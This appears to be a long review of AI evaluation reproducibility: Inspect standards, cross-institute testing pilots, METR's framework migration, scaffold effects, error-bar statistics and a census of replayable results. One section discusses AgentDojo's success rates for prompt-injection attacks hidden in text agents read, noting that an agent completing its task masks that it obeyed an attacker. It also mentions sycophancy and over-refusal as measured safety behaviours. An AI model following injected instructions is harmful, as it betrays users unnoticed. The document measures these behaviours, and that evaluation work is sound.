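A test that runs on its author's computer may fail on somebody else's, or produce scores for the wrong reasons. The Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard, by Black and colleagues, sets out what suppliers of agent tests must do to prevent this. Each submission must follow a template, pass automatic code checks, and include a user guide, notes for maintainers, and a metadata file. The guide must contain a canary string, a unique sequence of characters. If the string turns up in a model's training data, developers know that the test may have leaked too.

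Suppliers must also write unit tests for any tools or scorers they built themselves. A unit test is a small program that checks one piece of code. A test for the capitals scorer could give it "Canberra" and "Sydney" and confirm that it accepts only "Canberra". If the evaluation downloads outside material, another test must check that the download and set-up work.

The supplier must show that somebody can solve the test by providing an Inspect log with one solved item for each category of question. The supplier must also run the whole test on a frontier model and check the logs for failed calls or broken tools that could make the model seem weaker than it is. The standard forbids suppliers from encouraging an agent to do anything unsafe, illegal or unethical in the real world, but they can simulate a dangerous task or test a harmless part of it.

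Another part of the standard consists of recommendations:

- The main score should be a simple pass or fail, with more detailed scores beside it.
- Judge models should only compare an answer with a known correct one. Black and colleagues discourage asking a judge to rate an answer with a number, because such ratings have known problems with accuracy and bias.
- The test should be too hard for models to master within the next 12 to 24 months.
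- The author should ask an expert in the field how they would do the task, since experts often have tools that make it easier than it looks.

The standard's requirements are strongest on whether the code works. Solving one item shows that a category isn't impossible, but other items in it may still have wrong answers or missing files. The standard only recommends the steps that matter most for repeating a test later, which are using static copies of websites and fixed versions of software. Its wording is inconsistent, though, because it also says that suppliers "must" use fixed versions.

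### Extensions

The log of a long agent test can reach several gigabytes, so some extensions help people read transcripts. UK AISI lists Inspect Scout, from Meridian Labs, for analysing transcripts, and Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, for summarising, grouping and searching them. A tester might use such a tool to find every run in which an agent refused the task or reported a broken command. Inspect itself can turn logs into tables with one row per run, item, message or event, which makes statistics easier to recalculate.

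Inspect includes "eval sets", which run many tasks together and retry those that fail. When it retries an interrupted task, Inspect tries to keep the items the model has already finished, which saves money on expensive agent tests. Meridian's Inspect Flow organises large batches so that others can repeat them. Other extensions connect different kinds of sandbox, draw charts, or supply frameworks for particular research, such as Anthropic's Petri for testing ideas about how models behave.

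Academic researchers have also built on Inspect. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) used it to build a toolkit in which judge models look for flaws in multiple-choice tests. They valued its logs of the judges' work, its standard prompts and its interface for following runs. One test they examined was HellaSwag, the example of a multiple-choice task in Inspect's tutorial. The toolkit flagged every HellaSwag question for breaking at least two of 19 rules for writing good questions. The best judge models agreed with human reviewers on only about four-fifths of such checks, so some of these verdicts are probably wrong, but judging errors alone are unlikely to explain so strong a pattern. HellaSwag runs without difficulty in Inspect and its answers are easy to score, but that doesn't mean its questions are well written.

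## Do different teams using the same software get the same score?

The most direct evidence comes from October and November 2024, when UK AISI, US CAISI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model. On one test their first scores differed by more than five percentage points, although they had followed the same general method. They closed most of that gap only after exchanging code and logs.

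### The pilot of 2024

The three institutes were running a pilot for the international network to which they belong. They chose Llama-3.1 405B, a model from Meta with downloadable weights, and three public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, and MMMLU tests knowledge in fourteen languages. Only the Americans ran MMMLU. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the other results:

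| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1) | Prompting on SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four solved examples |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

On GSM8K, all three teams put eight solved examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples. When the teams read each other's transcripts, they traced the differences in their scores to token limits and to output parsing, the code that picks the final answer out of a reply. A low token limit can cut the model off before it states its answer, and a parser can miss a correct answer if it searches the wrong part of the reply. After the teams fixed these problems, Singapore's score for the same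 model rose by 6.3 points.

On SQuAD2.0, the teams wrote different prompts to see how much prompting mattered, and the American team spent extra time tuning its prompts. The American team's F1 score was 9.4 points higher than the British team's. F1 balances how much of the model's answer is right against how much of the right answer it includes. Both scores are valid, because the British team measured what the model does with simple instructions and the American team measured what it can do with tuned prompts.

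The teams used both Moonshot and Inspect, but the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published no scores by platform, so the pilot can't show whether the two frameworks give the same scores when every setting is the same. None of the causes of differing scores identified in the pilot was specific to either framework. Test authors choose the parsing, token limits and prompts in any framework, and two teams that both use Inspect can choose differently.

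### The exercise on agents

After a second exercise in February 2025, the network turned to agents. It published the first results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The participants, who came from eight countries and the European Commission, stressed that they were more interested in learning about testing methods than in how the models scored.

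One half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Singapore ran all the main tests on Moonshot, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and the other institutes marked the transcripts. This design couldn't show whether different teams get the same score from their own runs, but it showed how much results depend on the marker. Two judge models also marked each transcript pass or fail. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 per cent.

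Human markers also disagreed about whether a transcript showed harm, and some were more willing than others to label a task impossible to judge. The report gives two English pass rates for the same model, 57.1 per cent in Canada's chapter on Farsi and 60 per cent in France's chapter on French. Seah and colleagues don't explain the difference. One chapter may have left out the tasks that nobody could judge, which would change the percentage even if both chapters used the same marks.

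The other half, on hacking, used concepts from Inspect. UK AISI, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of exercises, Cybench, with 40 tasks, and the easier Intercode, with 79. To make sure that their set-ups matched, the institutes first ran baseline tests in which each model attempted every task ten times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings. The main charts group the results by model, benchmark and setting rather than by institute, so they don't show how closely the baseline scores agreed.

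Of the settings in the exercise, the choice of benchmark affected the score most. In the main statistical analysis, neither changing the prompt nor removing one tool had a significant effect. When the testers removed the Python tool, for example, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead. Doubling the token limit to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, although Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models.

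Temperature affected one model more than the other, but the report is inconsistent about which. In the detailed results, Model E gets worse as temperature rises and Model F barely changes, while the list of key findings reverses the two. The detailed version is more credible because it includes data. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures. Model F also had tighter limits on randomness from two other settings, which may be why temperature affected it less.

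Some failures came from the test environment. A keyword search of the Intercode transcripts found signs of such problems in 40 per cent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 per cent of Model E's. The prompt for one task gave the agent the wrong filename, `encrypt.txt` instead of `encrypt.py`, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser. Two teams with identical code could get different scores on that task if only one team's sandbox could reach the internet.

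### METR's move to Inspect

METR reported a full comparison of its own framework, Vivaria, with Inspect in January 2026. METR measures an AI model's "time horizon", which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR moved these measurements to Inspect, it also enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53. To separate the effects of the two changes, METR ran some models in all four combinations of framework and task set. The table gives the estimated time horizons in minutes.

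| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | not run | not run |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | not run | 320 |

The row for OpenAI's o3 most clearly separates the effect of the framework from that of the tasks. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect lowered the estimate by 17 per cent on the old tasks and raised it by 3 per cent on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks raised the estimate by 23 per cent under Vivaria and 53 per cent under Inspect, so the choice of tasks mattered more than the framework for this model. In general, METR attributes most of the change in its estimates to the tasks and to random variation between runs, and a relatively small share to the framework.

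GPT-4o and o3 still did significantly better on the old tasks under Vivaria when compared task by task. METR suspects that the scaffold it used there, including the prompts, drew slightly better performance from these two models. Some of the code around the model therefore changed along with the framework, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the framework's effect. The time horizon estimates are also noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was a third longer under Inspect, but its success on individual tasks did not differ significantly between the frameworks.

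METR also notes that its new estimates generally fall within the uncertainty ranges of the old ones, but two frameworks could disagree substantially and still produce overlapping ranges. The ranges allow for the possibility that METR might have picked entirely different tasks, and they are very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5 on the old tasks, the range under Vivaria was 104 to 1,285 minutes.

The new tasks also changed METR's estimate of the speed of AI progress. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 165 days in the old results and every 131 days in the new ones. METR thinks this is probably because the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, not because AI progress sped up. It re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

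### The code around the model

If a framework matters mainly through the scaffold that comes with it, a tester should be able to keep the framework, change the scaffold and see the score move. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, did this in Inspect with 139 GAIA questions at two levels of difficulty. He gave five models three attempts at each question with each of three scaffolds:

- **ReAct**, the standard agent loop, in the version that Inspect Evals supplies for GAIA.
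- **Planner-Actor-Rater**, in which the same model plays three roles: one divides up the work, one carries it out and one reviews it.
- **Planner-then-Executor**, in which the model writes a complete plan without tools and then follows it.

The largest difference was 28 percentage points, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scoring 56 per cent on the harder questions with ReAct and 84 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. These figures exclude runs that failed because Anthropic's service returned an error code that its client software couldn't read. Counting those runs as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points, because the error mostly affected the two scaffolds with separate planning.

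ReAct also had different tools from the other scaffolds. Starace had planned to give them all the same set, but ReAct kept its original one, with an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the others had web search and an editor. The 28 points therefore reflect both the scaffold and the tools. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the scaffold's effect. On the harder questions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 86.0 per cent with Planner-then-Executor and 75.2 per cent with Planner-Actor-Rater. The provider fault didn't affect Gemini, so this 11-point gap is better evidence that the scaffold alone can change a score.

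The choice of scaffold can even change which model scores higher. On the harder questions, Gemini scored about 69 per cent with ReAct and Opus scored 56. With Planner-Actor-Rater, Opus led by 84 to 75, again leaving out the faulty runs. If those runs count as failures, Gemini leads with both scaffolds. A reader who knows only that both teams "used Inspect" can't tell which scaffold each team used or how it counted faulty runs.

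Starace had expected stronger models to depend less on their scaffold. Anthropic's models fit that pattern on the easier questions once he removed the faulty runs, but on the harder ones Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. The scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed much less between scaffolds, with gaps of 4 and 6 points at the two difficulty levels. Because the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model and the difficulty of the task, no standard correction can adjust for it.

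In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, a larger study using his own code, Gringras (2026) found much smaller average effects. He analysed 60,112 responses from six models to four safety tests, which cover social bias, truthfulness, the refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's stated opinion). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Two of these, ReAct and a scaffold in which a second copy of the model criticises the answer, each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. Both drops were within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for effects too small to matter.

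His third scaffold, map-reduce, lowered the average by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model, and combines the results in a final call. Most of the tests were multiple-choice, and the splitting usually removed the answer options, so the separate calls received open questions and the test changed along with the scaffold. When Gringras compared multiple-choice and open versions of the same questions, scores on most of the tests differed by about 5 to 20 points, in both directions. He scored the two versions by different methods, so part of this difference may come from the marking.

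The averages also hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce made Claude Opus 4.6's score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4's 18.8 points better.

The two studies are compatible. GAIA questions often require an agent to search, read files and calculate, so it matters how the scaffold organises that work. Most of Gringras's questions are multiple choice, and only about a quarter of his ReAct runs used a tool, so there was little for the scaffold to organise. For agent tests, which include most tests of dangerous capabilities, Starace's results are probably the better guide, although he studied only one benchmark.

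Even careful researchers can run a different test from the one they planned. Gringras had to discard 2,000 responses because the service had used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the planned Gemini 3 Pro. An error in his answer-matching code also created a false 48-point gap on one test, which he found by reading the responses beside their scores. Starace had to patch his copy of Inspect so that Gemini could combine Google's search with other tools. Anyone who installed the same version without the patch would have had different software.

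### How Inspect Evals checks a copied test

Most tests in Inspect Evals are ports, meaning published tests that somebody has rewritten to run on Inspect. A port can contain mistakes, so contributors run a frontier model on it and compare the score with the one from the original version. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, July 2025) says that the two scores should agree to within 5 per cent and that contributors must investigate any larger difference. Such investigations are fairly common, because the original authors often leave out details such as the temperature.

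Contributors should run the whole test if they can. To save money, they often run a random subset instead, limited to 10 to 20 per cent of the items or $100. A small subset makes the 5 per cent rule much less informative. The rule doesn't specify whether it means percentage points or a proportion of the score, but percentage points are the more generous reading.

Suppose a model scores 60 per cent on 100 items. The standard error is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent interval, which is about ±9.6 points. A margin of ±5 points requires about 370 items:

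n = 1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370

With 100 items, the rule will often be wrong. If the reference score is 60 per cent and the port is perfect, chance alone will put the result more than five points from the reference in about a quarter of checks. If a fault in the port lowers the true score to 52, the port will still pass about three times in ten. The problem is worse for an expensive agent test. At $2 per attempt, $100 buys 50 attempts, which gives a margin of almost ±14 points.

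This calculation slightly overstates the error in one respect. The subset comes from the same fixed list of questions as the reference score, so a 20 per cent sample already includes part of what the contributor wants to estimate. Accounting for this narrows the margin by about a tenth at most. But the reference score also has some random error, which widens the margin.

NIST's *New Report*, which summarises February 2026 work by US CAISI and others at NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, and generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all questions of the same kind. Someone checking a port needs only benchmark accuracy, because both versions contain the same questions. If the test is small, running all of it several times can make that estimate precise. Someone who wants to know whether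 a model is good at hacking in general needs generalised accuracy, and repeating the same 40 tasks helps less with that.

Scores alone would be a weak check even with many items, because two faults can cancel each other out. Contributors also read logs to confirm that a model or a person can complete the tasks, and this may catch more errors than the 5 per cent rule. The institutes in the pilot found their parsing problem by reading transcripts, and Gringras found his false 48-point gap the same way.

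### How many repeats are enough

Abbas and colleagues took their method for choosing the number of epochs from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, divides the uncertainty in a score into two parts. One comes from the questions, since a different selection might have been easier or harder. The other comes from the random variation in the model's answers. With n questions and K epochs, the formula is:

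variance of the score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question / K) / n

The standard error is the square root of this variance. More epochs reduce only the part of the variance that comes from the model. Miller recommends raising K only until that part is much smaller than the variance between questions, because further epochs would cost money and hardly improve the result.

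In Miller's example, the questions range evenly from those the model never gets right to those it always does. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Two epochs cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of epochs can cut it by more than two-thirds. The margin of error depends on the square root of the variance, so four epochs narrow it by about 29 per cent. Four times as many questions would halve the margin, so new questions are usually the better choice for a tester who can add either.

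To apply the rule, Abbas and colleagues run 100 random items for ten epochs, estimate both variances and calculate how many epochs the full test needs. Experiments in the exercise on hacking agents led to a similar conclusion. Uncertainty fell over the first five epochs and then levelled off, so five more attempts at each task added little. The repeats were still worthwhile, because a single attempt would have been misleading for many tasks. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same on 39.

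Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to make answers more consistent, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at that temperature. At zero, a model will always get right a true-or-false question that it would otherwise get right 60 per cent of the time, and always get wrong one that it would otherwise get right 40 per cent of the time. The answers no longer vary between repeats, but the differences between questions grow. In one of Miller's examples, the variance between questions triples, and more repeats cannot reduce it.

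A score can also be less certain when its questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands one passage may get several answers wrong. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula gave.

### Comparing two scores on the same questions

The simplest way to compare two scores is to check whether their margins of error overlap. This ignores useful information when both models have answered the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so it says little about which model is better. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which removes much of this shared difficulty:

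standard error = standard deviation of the differences / √n

The tester subtracts one model's score from the other's on each question, then calculates the average difference and how much the differences vary. The same method works for comparing one model's scores in two frameworks, or its scores on an original test and a ported version.

Suppose Model A gets 300 of 500 questions right and Model B gets 320, a lead of four points for B. If the tester treats the scores as unrelated, the 95 per cent interval for the lead runs from −2 to +10 points, so A could be the better model. Now suppose the tester has the same scores but also knows which questions each model got right: the models agree on 440 questions, B alone is right on 40, and A alone is right on 20. The paired interval, which uses this information, runs from about +1 to +7 points, so B is probably better.

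METR used a paired test to detect that GPT-4o and o3 did better under Vivaria, a difference that the wide ranges around their time horizons would have hidden. A paired test would also suit the 2024 GSM8K results, where the UK and US scores still differed by 1.6 points after debugging. The margins the two institutes reported match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Without pairing, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 0.1 to 3.1 points, so the agreement was close but perhaps not complete. A paired comparison could have settled this, but it requires the marks for each question, which a published average doesn't contain.

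Ranking many models makes the problem worse, because some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) presents a free software package that performs Miller's calculations and corrects for the number of comparisons. The paper re-examines one public ranking, in which a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

Miller also gives a formula for the number of questions a test needs. To detect a true difference of three points 80 per cent of the time, a tester needs about 969 questions, even if the answers do not vary randomly and the models moderately agree on which questions are hard. A test with 198 questions can reliably detect differences of at least 13.2 points with one answer to each question, or at least 7.5 points with ten epochs. On the same assumptions, a test with 40 tasks, the size of Cybench, could reliably detect only differences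 of about 17 points or more, even with ten epochs.

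## What must be published before a past result can be checked?

Readers need the marks for each question to compare two scores properly, but a published average leaves them out. Without those marks, it is also hard to check whether an old score was right. Anyone with the code can run the test again, but this produces new answers rather than the ones the old score was based on.

### Why a rerun can't settle an old claim

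Suppose an institute reports in March that a model solved 62 of 100 hacking exercises. In October an outsider runs the same code on the same model and gets 54. The gap could come from a mistake by the institute in March, a change to the model, a software update or chance, and the outsider can't tell which from the October answers.

Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, argue that running a test again produces new evidence and therefore answers a new question. The new run may be valuable in itself, but it can't reconstruct what happened in the original test.

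How much this matters depends on the claim. If the institute had said only that the model could solve one particular exercise, a clean success in October would be good evidence of that ability. Many published claims are more specific, giving a score or ranking several models, and officials or companies may already have acted on them. Checking whether the March figure was correct requires claim replay, using the March answers.

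### A census of 124 evaluations

In August 2026 Qin and Tong of Wuhan University reported how often outsiders could do this for the tests in Inspect Evals. Working from one fixed version of the repository, they found 129 candidate evaluations. They excluded AgentDojo, which they had already audited, and four others that relied on downloads whose contents could change without notice, leaving 124.

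For each test, the researchers wrote down a question that the published results might answer, such as which system scores highest. They then searched the repository, the paper behind the test, and the documentation and data these linked to. They checked, in a fixed order, whether they could identify the code and data behind the result, whether there was one clear claim about one kind of outcome, and whether anyone had published the outputs. They stopped at the first missing item and recorded what they would have needed to continue. They didn't fill gaps with new runs or guesses.

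Only 14 of the 124 evaluations, or 11 per cent, passed every check. The other 110 stopped somewhere along the way. Seven of those stops came from a separate random draw of ten evaluations, and the other 103 came from the main review, for these reasons:

| First thing missing or unclear | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Code, data or results that somebody could tie to the claim | 47 |
| Stored outputs for comparing systems on the same items | 35 |
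| Records of what the judge model saw and decided | 9 |
| A common type of outcome | 4 |
| Measures that address the same target | 4 |
| A rule for missing results | 2 |
| One clear claim to test | 1 |
| The final state of the sandbox | 1 |

An evaluation would fall into the largest group if, for example, a web page gave a score but nothing showed which version of the scorer produced it. Because Qin and Tong stopped checking each evaluation at the first gap, the later reasons are probably more common than the table shows. Some of the 47 evaluations in the first row may also lack stored outputs.

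Qin and Tong describe each case in the random draw in detail. One of the seven failures is GDM InterCode CTF, a set of 78 hacking tasks. Its documentation gives overall scores for two completed runs and mentions a Gemini run that stopped after 42 tasks, but it doesn't list which tasks each model solved. Counting Gemini's 36 unfinished tasks as failures would mean inventing results, and leaving them out would mean scoring Gemini on a different test. A small table of passes and failures for each task would have solved most of the problem.

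The public release of MMIU, a test with 11,698 questions about images, includes a dataset of about 25.5 gigabytes but not the models' answers, which would fit in a far smaller file. MMMU, another image test, has 53 open questions that a judge model marks, and its release omits both the models' answers and the judge's verdicts.

Agent Bench results are harder to check because the scorer runs scripts in the sandbox after the agent has finished, to test whether it left the files and programs in the right state. The agent's written answer isn't enough to repeat that test. Inspect normally deletes the sandbox, so the tester has to decide beforehand to save it or a sufficient record of its final state.

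Inspect was rarely the obstacle. Its logs can hold much of the information missing from these replays, but testers hadn't published the logs in a form that others could connect to the result.

### When the same outcomes give different rankings

Even a complete set of outcomes may not settle a claim, because people can count them differently. Qin and Tong show this with AgentDojo, the test of attacks hidden in text an agent reads. The results of its individual runs are public, so Qin and Tong could apply different counting methods to the same outcomes. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better.

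| Way of counting | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published method | 1.1 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| All available runs | 1.1 | 14.1 | 27.2 |
| Average across groups of tasks | 1.5 | 26.7 | 30.7 |
| Only runs in which the agent also did the user's task | 1.3 | 32.0 | 19.7 |
| The worst group of tasks | 3.8 | 66.7 | 57.1 |

The published percentages correspond to 131 successful attacks on Gemini and 171 on GPT-4o-mini, in 629 runs each, so Gemini looks safer. But if a checker counts only the runs in which the agent also completed the user's task, Gemini's rate rises to 32.0 per cent and GPT-4o-mini's falls to 19.7 per cent, which reverses the ranking.

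Both calculations can be useful. The published method estimates how often an attack works. The narrower count is relevant to attacks that users may not notice, because an agent that finishes its task gives little sign that it also followed an attacker's instructions. But the narrower count excludes every attack that succeeded while the user's task failed, and because the models completed different tasks, it compares them on different sets of runs.

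The second row of the table shows how much the choice of runs can affect a result. Gemini's 14.1 per cent corresponds to 134 successful attacks in 949 runs. These include 320 additional runs with only three successes, which lowered Gemini's rate by almost seven points. The figures for the other two models didn't change, which suggests that they had no additional runs.

Qin and Tong's abstract describes both the published method and the count that reverses the ranking as "documented". But their appendix lists the reversing count as their own proposal and classes it as disputed, so they left it out of their main analysis. That analysis uses only the first two rows of the table, which give the same ranking. The example shows that a different question can produce a different ranking, but it is weak evidence that AgentDojo's published ranking is wrong.

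Claude comes first in all five rows, so a reader can be more confident about the winner than about the order below it. But that confidence depends on which methods the checker includes. In a separate analysis of three search systems, Qin and Tong found that the same system won under five selected measures, but each of the three could win when they expanded the list to 25.

The census includes BBEH, a test made up of 23 sets of reasoning problems. Its copy in Inspect Evals gives results for GPT-4o alongside those in the original paper, so the two versions can be compared. With a simple average across the sets, GPT-4o scores 22.1 per cent on the Inspect version and 22.8 in the paper. BBEH's own rule uses a harmonic mean, which very low scores pull down sharply, with a small adjustment for zeros. By that rule, GPT-4o scores 7.9 per cent on the Inspect version and 6.0 in the paper.

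The copied version looks slightly harder by one average and easier by the other. The choice of average could also affect whether it passes the 5 per cent check for copied tests. Both gaps are smaller than five percentage points, but as a proportion of the original score, the gap is about 3 per cent with the simple average and 31 per cent with the harmonic mean.

### How much weight the census can bear

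The census is a preprint by two authors, and many of its results depend on their judgements about which claim to examine in each evaluation and which ways of counting to accept. They used AI tools, mainly OpenAI's Codex, to help develop the method, write the code and support the audits, and say that they reviewed this work. A second program repeats their arithmetic but doesn't test whether their judgements were sound.

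The study looked only at public material that could be linked to a particular version of the test. An evaluation therefore counts as a stop even if a researcher keeps the original logs on a private server and would send them to anyone who asked. That is reasonable for a study of what the public can check, but a stop doesn't mean that the evidence no longer exists.

Some of the claims that Qin and Tong tried to check are also debatable. The Inspect version of FrontierScience, a set of 160 expert-level science questions, comes with a demonstration in which one model answers 15 questions in each of two formats. Qin and Tong asked which system performs best on the test and recorded a stop, partly because there were no outputs from a second system. But the demonstration didn't compare systems, so its author could fairly reply that it made no such claim. The same may be true of some of the 35 evaluations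 without comparable outputs.

The standard is fairly lenient in other ways. All three evaluations that passed in the random draw passed on the basis of printed tables of results. For TheAgentCompany, a set of simulated office jobs, the documentation lists two models' scores on 34 tasks. Qin and Tong could work out from these that one model earned more partial credit (36 per cent against 22), while the other fully completed more tasks (five against four). They couldn't check whether the scorer had marked any task correctly, because the documentation didn't include the raw outputs. Outsiders can therefore recalculate the results of some of the 14 successes, but they can't repeat the marking.

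The census describes only one version of Inspect Evals. Since 8 May 2026, new tests have stayed in their authors' own repositories and Inspect Evals has only listed them in a register, so later practice may be better or worse. The collection consists largely of public benchmarks, and the census doesn't measure how well outsiders can check government reports of findings about new models.

The census supports the conclusion that, even in a well-maintained public collection, having the test code usually doesn't enable an outsider to confirm an old result. The gap between 14 and 110 is large enough that this conclusion would hold even if quite a few cases were disputed. The census does not show that any of the 110 results is wrong, because a correct score can lack evidence just as easily as an incorrect one.

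Qin and Tong haven't shown that stricter publication rules would fix the problem at a reasonable cost. They propose a trial with newly released tests, in which some teams would publish the additional records and others would follow their usual practice. The trial would measure how many claims outsiders could replay, how long this took and whether it changed any decisions.

### METR's correction

METR's measurements of time horizons show how a more complete release lets people check past results. Its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which METR updates with new measurements, links to the analysis code and raw data. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in the analysis that had affected its results for every model.

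METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on about 230 tasks:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero, so the chance of success is one half. The number β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The program tries to find the values of h and β that best match the results.

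Until 3 March 2026, the program also penalised large values of β. Statisticians often use such a penalty, called regularization, to stop a curve from fitting random noise too closely. Here it made every curve slightly too flat. Most of the tasks are shorter than the strongest models' time horizons, and none takes a person more than 30 hours, so the program has many results to fit at the short end and few at the long end. A flatter curve fitted to these results stays above 50 per cent for longer, which made the strongest models' horizons too long. Removing the penalty lowered the 50 per cent time horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. For weak models, the penalty had tended to make the horizon too short.

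The mistake had the opposite effect on the 80 per cent time horizon, the length of task that a model should complete four times out of five. This horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and a lower β means a flatter curve. If h is 12 hours, the 80 per cent horizon is about 1 hour 11 minutes with a β of 0.6 and 45 minutes with a β of 0.5. The penalty therefore made models look less reliable on short tasks than they were.

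METR's January comparison of Vivaria and Inspect came before the correction, so its time horizons contain the mistake. METR used the same method for both frameworks, so the comparison between them is probably more reliable than the individual figures.

Rerunning the tests with the same analysis code would never have revealed this error, because the code would have repeated the faulty calculation. Somebody had to read the code, question the method or fit the curve another way to find it. Once METR knew about the error, it could recalculate the horizons from stored results, including those of models that companies had since withdrawn.

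Neither METR's explanation nor its list of updates names the person who found the mistake. METR's own staff may have noticed it, so the case doesn't show that publishing the code led to the discovery. There is better evidence that outsiders use the data. Gus Hamilton fitted a different kind of curve to METR's results, and METR then included that method among the alternatives it tested.

Those tests give a sense of how large the correction was. For recent models, METR found that other reasonable curves could lower the 50 per cent horizon by up to 35 per cent and raise the 80 per cent horizon by up to 100 per cent. The margins of error were already wider than this, often a factor of two in each direction. Outsiders need the data to try other curves themselves, because the headline figure reflects only METR's choice.

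About 85 per cent of METR's tasks are private, so outsiders can't read most of the instructions or solutions. They can check how METR calculates a time horizon from recorded successes, but for most tasks they have to trust that a recorded success was real.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's main document on this subject is AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which US CAISI wrote. It covers how to choose benchmarks, run tests, and analyze and report results. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary. NIST doesn't appear to have issued a final version, and the international network's guidance of July 2026 still links to the draft.

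The draft asks evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. In comments to NIST, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy alone isn't enough and that evaluators should treat reliability as a main objective. To check reliability, readers would need the result of each attempt, because two models can both average 50 per cent when one always solves the same half of the tasks and the other solves every task half the time.

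*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and gives more detail on records. It recommends that outside evaluators keep full logs of the tested model and any judge model. They should also record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the code, and all relevant settings. They should label each version of a test and mark each log as coming from a trial run or a final one.

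But the guidance tells evaluators to retain these logs, not to publish them, so an evaluator could follow it completely and still leave outsiders unable to check a score. Retaining the logs does let the evaluator show them to an auditor or publish them later.

The glossary also recommends preregistration, in which researchers write down and review their methods before collecting data. This would help with disputes like the one over AgentDojo. If the evaluators had decided how to count in advance, nobody could suspect them of picking the ranking they preferred, although others could still argue that a different count was more useful.

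The Canadian institute sets out its own minimum for disclosure in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on the website of ISED, Canada's industry ministry. It asks evaluators to disclose the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The description of the method should include the formula or code for the score and, if a model did the marking, that model's version and prompt. The institute also wants evaluators to publish a confidence interval in almost every case. They may withhold material that could help attackers or that would spoil the test.

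A reader could use this information to interpret a score and perhaps to repeat the test. But the list doesn't include the tested model's answers, so it isn't enough for claim replay. The table compares the list with the network's guidance and with the minimum release that Qin and Tong propose.

| Material | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | ISED | Qin and Tong |
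|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Record | Disclose | Release |
| Judge's version and prompt | Record | Disclose | Release |
| Judge's verdict on each item | Keep | Not listed | Release |
| Model's output on each item | Keep | Not listed | Release, if the claim depends on it |
| Way of calculating the score | Document | Disclose | Release, with the rule for missing results |
| Margin of error | Report | Report | Not listed |
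| Conflicts of interest | Not listed | Disclose | Not listed |

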